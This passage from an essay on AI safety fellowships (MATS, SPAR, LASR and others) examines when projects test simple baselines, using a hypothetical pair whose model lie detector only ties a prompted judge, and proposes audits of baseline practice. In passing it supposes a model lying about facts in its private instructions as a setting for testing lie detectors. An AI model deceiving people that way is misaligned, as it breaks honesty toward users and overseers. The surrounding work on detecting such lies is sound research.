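The pair could instead claim that their detector is cheaper than the judge. If it reads activations that the model computes anyway, it costs almost nothing per answer, while the judge requires a call to a second model. At a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent per call, judging ten million answers a day would cost $10,000 a day. But a claim about cost needs a different baseline. The linear probe from day 8 is also nearly free, and it got 158 of the first 200 test answers right, or 79%. The pair have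 to give it a fair amount of tuning, score it again on the new answers, and try a smaller, cheaper judge too. If the tuned probe reaches 87%, the detector has no advantage on cost either.

They could also look for lies on which the prompt should fail. Commenting on someone else's early demonstration, Marks advised that if simple techniques work in the current setting but shouldn't work in general, the researchers should decide which properties would rule those techniques out and choose a setting that has them. One such property here is that the text of an answer contains no sign of the lie. For example, a model might lie about a fact that appears only in its private instructions, so a judge reading only the answer couldn't check it. The strongest simple method in that setting would be a judge that can also read the instructions, so the pair need to run that too.

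The danger is that the pair will keep trying settings until the detector wins one. If the two methods are equally good everywhere and the pair test ten separate settings, there is about a 22% chance that at least one shows a significant win for the detector. Before collecting any answers, they should write down which setting they expect to favour the detector and why. They should also report the settings where it didn't win.

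Stopping is reasonable if nobody needs a cheaper detector and the pair can't think of a realistic lie that the prompt would miss. They would lose a paper, but they could post two pages with the prompt and the scores in a day.

With six days left, they should probably report the tie, spend an afternoon measuring costs, and leave the harder lies for the extension if they get one. They could leave out the colleague's prompt, but anyone else could write it in an afternoon.

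### Finishing the paper in the extension

Many MATS projects reach publication only in the extension phase, when fellows have time for the experiments that a late baseline requires. According to MATS, about 75% of the 36 fellows in the Spring 2024 extension published their results in some form, including blog posts and code as well as papers. MATS also gives a figure of 57% for peer-reviewed or conference papers, but describes it in one place as a share of those who published (about 15 fellows) and in another as a share of the whole cohort (about 21). Both counts are approximate because MATS's surveys for its report had only 16 and 18 replies. The extension lasted four months then and now lasts six to twelve, so recent cohorts may well have done better.

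Mentors were less involved during that extension, and research managers took on more, meeting fellows weekly and helping with conference submissions. A weak baseline can more easily go unnoticed then, because the mentor, who is most likely to recognise it, sees the project less often. The research manager can help by asking who outside the project has tried to improve the baseline.

The extension began on 1 April, about seven weeks before the 22 May paper deadline for NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Fellows aiming for a date like that should send a reader their main chart and the full baseline prompt by the end of April, even if they haven't written the paper yet, because the reader can improve the prompt without it.

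## Who is responsible and how consistently the checks are made

The colleague who matched the hypothetical pair's detector with a better prompt on day 54 had no duty to look for a stronger baseline. Neither did anyone who saw the project before her, though several of them could have insisted on one.

| Who | What they can withhold | When they can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Fellow | The claim that the new method is better | From day 1 |
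| Mentor | Agreement to the project, a reference, the endorsement for an extension | From week 1 |
| Research manager | Almost nothing, but can report a gap to the mentor | Every week |
| Plan grader | Points that count towards the extension | After week 6 |
| Program leadership | Places and funding in the extension, a mentor's place in the next cohort | Mostly before and after the program |
| Lab team lead | Staff time, computing, support for publication | Whenever the team reviews its projects |
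| Outside reviewer | Acceptance by a conference, a favourable comment | After most of the work |

Fellows can test a prompt as a baseline without permission, but they also have the most to lose from the result. The Winter 2026 fellow in Team Shard advised newcomers not to look for jobs during the program, because earning a good reference from a mentor was a far more valuable use of their time. A fellow who depends on that reference may not want to tell the mentor in week 2 that a prompt works as well as the mentor's idea.

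Mentors have the most leverage, but refusing to endorse a fellow is a harsh penalty for a missing baseline and comes too late to improve the project. Refusals of any kind also seem uncommon. MATS accepted roughly 80% of the fellows who applied for extensions in recent cohorts, and Pivotal, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London, accepted about 90% in its last cohort. A mentor achieves more by asking for the prompt's score before agreeing to the project.

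Responsibility is clearer in a lab team than in a fellowship. The lead usually decides which projects go ahead, sees the results and has a say in what the team publishes, so one person can ask for a baseline and stop the project if nobody runs one. But this doesn't guarantee an early check. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had an experienced lead and still spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders before comparisons on actual tasks changed the team's view of them. When the idea is the lead's own, the people best placed to challenge it may be reluctant to, because they work for the lead.

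### A broker between mentors and fellows

The Winter 2026 fellow came to see MATS as a kind of broker between mentors and fellows, neither of whom is officially part of it. MATS needs impressive mentors to attract good fellows and good fellows to attract mentors, so it has to sell itself to both.

This is one participant's view, but it fits what MATS publishes. MATS announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors for Summer 2026, and describes its mentorship as "intentionally varied". A rule about baselines would need the cooperation of about 100 researchers, many of whom have full-time jobs elsewhere and could mentor for another program instead. Some researchers already mentor for more than one program. Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, is listed as a mentor by both Pivotal and LASR Labs, a London program in which small teams write a paper. Julian Stastny of Redwood Research is listed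 by both Pivotal and Astra, a fellowship in Berkeley. A strict program might lose mentors like these to a more relaxed one, although a single extra question would be unlikely to drive anyone away.

Two organisations sometimes share a fellowship. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs Astra. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* lists three mentors, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, who take part through their own company's fellowship, run jointly with Constellation. Fellows in the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, a pilot that started in September 2026, have OpenAI mentors but can work from Constellation's offices. Each organisation could easily assume that the other looks after research standards.

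OpenAI gives fellows credits for its public models but no access to internal systems (OpenAI, 2026). If the strongest simple method for a project is an internal classifier or an unreleased model, the fellow can't run it and may not know that it exists. Only the mentor can run the comparison or warn the fellow that the paper's baseline is weaker than what the company already has, and confidentiality may prevent even the warning.

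Two programs have set out in writing how research managers and supervisors divide their work. In *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*, GovAI makes the manager primarily responsible for seeing that 10 to 15 fellows set clear goals and timelines, and the supervisor for feedback on their work. GovAI's fellows study governance, so few of them need a baseline, but the wording would suit any program. The Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship describes a similar split, in which an external expert gives each fellow an hour-long call every week. A research manager on the fellowship's staff handles project management and comments on the research where the manager's expertise overlaps with it.

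A baseline check involves both the mentor's job and the research manager's, because it needs a judgement about method and a date. A workable division is for the mentor to name the simple method, the fellow to run it, and the research manager to ask for the score on an agreed day. If the check doesn't happen, the mentor should answer for it, because the fellow may not know which methods exist and the manager may not know whether a score is any good.

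### Six streams in one program

MATS's stream descriptions for Summer 2026 give some idea of how much mentors differ.

| Stream | Regular meetings | Who chooses the project | Other contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations (theory of when people can trust AI) | One hour alone and two hours in a group each week | Mentor and fellow, by week 2 | Outside collaborators may join the group |
| AI control (keeping untrusted models in check) | One hour a week, on the fellow's research log | Fellow, from several proposals or their own idea | Daily Slack updates, with replies within two days |
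| Cybersecurity benchmarks | One hour a week | Mentors assign the direction | Replies within a day |
| Alignment Research Center (mathematical theory of neural networks) | At least an hour a week, often two or three | Mentor and fellow, to fit the centre's goals | About a quarter of the time with other researchers |
| Large joint stream | One project meeting a week | Researchers pitch, fellows state preferences | Some teams meet daily without mentors |
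| Arthur Conmy (interpretability) | One hour a week, in a group | Mentor and fellow discuss ideas | Frequent unscheduled meetings |

Over 12 weeks, the agent foundations fellow would spend 36 hours in scheduled meetings and the AI control fellow 12. This difference probably matters less for baselines than who chooses the project. In the cybersecurity stream, the mentors assign the direction and let fellows decide how to pursue it, so the mentors should know whether existing tests are already adequate. A fellow who pitches an original idea in the control stream has to find that out alone, unless the mentor asks about it.

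Mentors also give feedback differently, which affects what they can notice. The control mentor reads a log of the week's work, and if the fellow records each run, a prompt unchanged since week 2 would be easy to spot. Conmy likes to be closely involved and says it is easier for him to steer a project than to teach someone from scratch to execute quickly. His fellows probably rely less on their own judgement about baselines, but they may also get less practice at it. In the joint stream, each project has a primary mentor who makes the main decisions on its milestones. This is the clearest assignment of responsibility among the six, and it would be simple to extend to baselines.

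Among these streams, only Conmy's mentions comparison with baseline techniques. The omission makes sense for the agent foundations stream, because a proof has no test set. The nearest equivalent is to check whether a known theorem already gives the result. The omission tells us little about the control stream, whose mentor may ask about baselines in every meeting without advertising it.

### What the programs put in writing

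Other programs publish about as little on the subject. The largest is SPAR (Supervised Program for Alignment Research), a part-time remote program that says it offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. In the table, "not stated" refers only to a program's public documents. Staff handbooks and conversations may well cover what those documents leave out.

| Program | Written proposal | Its reviewer | Checkpoints | Consequence of failing one | Baselines named |
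|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Research Plan, around week 6 | Blind reviewers | Plan and poster presentation | Can count against the fellow in extension decisions | In one stream's description |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| SPAR | Yes, by the mentor | SPAR's organisers | Midterm and final reports | Not stated | Not stated |
| LASR Labs | Not stated | Not stated | Choice of project after week 0, submitted paper | Not stated | Not stated |
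| Astra | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Pivotal | Yes, in about 2024 | Research managers | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| ERA | Yes, used in choosing a mentor | Research managers | Symposium talk and written output | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Not stated | Not stated | Substantial output at the end | Not stated | Not stated |

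The table leaves out AI Safety Camp and Apart Research, whose documents still need the same check. The Anthropic row is empty partly because Anthropic's fellows choose from ideas that researchers pitch. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) adds only that the fellows typically publish their work. In Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, host organisations also pitch the projects, and fellows meet a mentor and a research manager every week.

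The Pivotal entry may be out of date. An old Pivotal advertisement, which refers readers to the 2024 fellowship, lists reviewing research proposals among a research manager's duties. By 2025, applicants applied directly to mentors, which Pivotal said "ensures that research projects are well-scoped from the start". A mentor who has thought about a question for years is more likely to know the simple methods, but "ensures" is too strong, because experienced researchers also overlook simple methods, as the Google DeepMind team did.

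SPAR is in the best position to ask about baselines early, because its mentors write their proposals before any mentee applies. An older timetable in SPAR's *Information on being a mentor* set the proposal deadline seven weeks before projects began, which is ample time for a mentor to try a prompt as a baseline. SPAR asks for a suitable topic, a clear theory of change and work that fits into three months. Adding a question about the simplest existing method and how well it performs would cover every project in the round.

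SPAR may also need the question more than other programs do. It looks for mentors with the research experience of a late PhD student or a MATS fellow, so some of them were newcomers themselves not long ago. SPAR said on an older site that it adjusts the bar for a proposal's rigour to the mentor's experience, but it didn't say in which direction. Once a project begins, mentors largely decide how to run it, though *Mentor*, a 2025 listing for the program, describes a midterm and a final written report as mandatory. No public document explains who reads these reports closely enough to notice a missing comparison.

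According to LASR Labs, its participants spend "week 0" critically evaluating a handful of projects, then state their preferences and join teams of three or four. They could run a prompt on each proposed task in a day or two and use the scores to decide which projects they prefer. LASR Labs also looks for people who like "group accountability". That could help, because someone in a team of four is likely to think of trying a prompt, though each member may assume that another has already done it.

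The required final output affects what a team does when a simple method works best. If the pair's prompt had scored 97% in week 2, they would have had a useful result but no detector. ERA accepts many kinds of written work, including replication reports and code with evaluations, so a short account of the prompt would probably count. LASR teams have to submit a paper. A preprint is enough, but a team that wants a conference acceptance has a reason to keep working on the more impressive method. OpenAI's fellows can submit a benchmark or a dataset, so they could publish the test questions that the prompt solved, or preferably harder ones.

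The public evidence of consistency therefore concerns the programs' stated procedures. Most of these programs promise weekly contact with a mentor, several add a weekly meeting with a research manager, and five of the eight state some checkpoint or required final output. LASR had three papers accepted to the main NeurIPS conference in 2025, which is some outside evidence of quality but doesn't show whether anyone ran a simple method in the first two weeks. No program in the table appears to have published how many of its projects included a baseline, or how many ran one early.

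### An audit

A program could have one person produce that count in a few weeks. The auditor should start with the projects that existed at the end of week 2 rather than the finished papers, because a team that found a prompt was enough and dropped its project would have no paper to count, even though the check worked. Pivotal's *9 Weeks of Mentored AI Safety Research in London* reports that most fellows complete a paper or report of 10 to 20 pages, so most projects should be easy to examine. For the rest, the auditor would have to ask the people involved.

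The auditor draws a random sample, sets aside projects with no method to compare, and records four things about each of the others:

- whether a simple method has a score on the same task
- how many versions of it the team tried
- who first asked for it
- the week in which it first had a score

Papers rarely record who suggested a baseline or when, so anyone auditing these checks needs dated slides, Slack messages and experiment logs. Interviews are less reliable, because fellows may remember running the baseline earlier than they did. A second person should independently classify some of the projects, since a linear probe can be the baseline in one paper and the new method in another.

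Suppose the sample contains 20 projects that propose a method, and 14 of them include a simple baseline. The natural estimate is 70%, but another 20 projects would have given a somewhat different figure. For a proportion p in a sample of n, the Wilson interval, which works better in small samples than the usual formula, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.7, n = 20 and z = 1.96, the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 85%, so the program would not know whether half its method projects lack a baseline or only one in seven. With 42 of 60 projects, the estimate is still 70%, but the interval narrows to between 57% and 80%. If those 60 were all the program's method projects, 70% would be the exact figure for that cohort, and the interval would matter only for predicting later cohorts.

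The timing of the checks might be less encouraging than the total. In this invented sample, the 14 baselines break down as follows:

| Who first asked | Weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–10 | Week 11 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Mentor | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Research manager | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Outside reader | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Only five of the 20 projects (25%, interval about 11% to 47%) had an early check. A program that counted baselines in finished papers would report 70% and miss how few were run early. The five projects with late checks were in the same position as the pair on day 54, with a result they could report but hardly use.

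Projects with the same mentor are not independent. If the 20 projects came from ten mentors with two each, and each mentor either always asked for a baseline or never did, the confidence interval for the 70% figure would widen to roughly 40% to 89%. The auditor can reduce this dependence by sampling one project per mentor.

Two projects per mentor are far too few for a program to rank its mentors by their audit results. If 50 mentors had two projects each, and each project had a 70% chance of having a baseline, four or five mentors would have no baseline in either project by chance alone. Publishing their names would be unfair, and mentors who expected it would have a reason to make their fellows add a token baseline. The program should report totals and let mentors see their own results privately.

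Improvement is also hard to detect in small samples. If 14 of 20 projects have a baseline in one cohort and 18 of 20 in the next, the new rule or reminder may have worked, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in four. Detecting a real rise from 70% to 90% four times out of five takes about 60 projects in each cohort. Only the largest programs have that many, so smaller programs would have to pool several cohorts or share a common audit form.

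### One rule or each mentor's judgement

The simplest way to make the checks more consistent is to require every project to report a simple baseline by the end of week 2. This would mainly help fellows whose mentors are remote, busy or inexperienced, because whether their projects get checked currently depends on luck. It would also protect fellows who are nervous about questioning a mentor's idea, because the request comes from the program.

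The rule would fit some projects badly. MATS now has seven tracks, including theory, policy and governance, biosecurity, and one for people who want to found organisations. A baseline score would make little sense for a future founder or a theorist. The rule would also cause trouble for exploratory projects in the empirical track, such as those in Jack Lindsey's style, where researchers settle on a task only after a month or two. Fellows could respond by inventing a task just to have something to measure, which is worse than having no baseline.

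A more general danger is that fellows will treat the check as a formality. A fellow who has to report a number by Friday can write a careless prompt in ten minutes, record a score of 61%, and start on the detector with the program's apparent approval. A careless score is worse than no score, because the mentor may believe that the fellow has made a proper check.

A good mentor knows when a baseline is pointless, which one is strong, and whether the fellow gave it a fair chance. But if baseline checks are left to mentors, whether they get made depends on which mentor a fellow has, and newcomers can't tell in advance which ones will make them.

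Whether to require an early check depends largely on whether a rule would make careful mentors careless. Suppose that 70 of 100 method projects get a genuine early check without a rule. If a rule extends the check to 24 more, but half of those checks are perfunctory, the program gains 12 genuine ones. That gain disappears if more than about one in six of the 70 careful teams start treating the check as a form to fill in. This seems unlikely if the form is short, though nobody has measured it. If far fewer than 70 projects get a genuine check now, which is quite possible, a rule could add many more genuine checks and would put fewer existing ones at risk.

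A better option than either is to ask every fellow the same questions and let the mentor judge the answers. In week 2, the program asks each fellow in the empirical track which simple method they have tried, what it scored, and what they would do if it were enough. "None, because we don't have a task yet" is an acceptable answer if it comes with a date for deciding on one. The mentor replies in a sentence, and the research manager follows up if either the fellow or the mentor hasn't written anything. Nobody grades the answers, because grades would reward flattering numbers.

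If the question carries no points, some fellows and mentors will ignore it. A stronger version would require an answer, but no particular score, from anyone applying to the extension. A theorist could still say in one line that the question doesn't apply.

Programs could test the question before adopting it for everyone. MATS, for example, could put the question to a random half of its empirical streams and audit both halves afterwards. If early checks rose from 25% of projects to 60%, about 28 projects in each half would usually be enough to detect the change. Projects in a stream share mentors, so more would be needed, and MATS might have to combine two or three of the three cohorts it now runs each year. Fellows also talk to each other, so some in the other half would hear about the question and run the prompt anyway, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.
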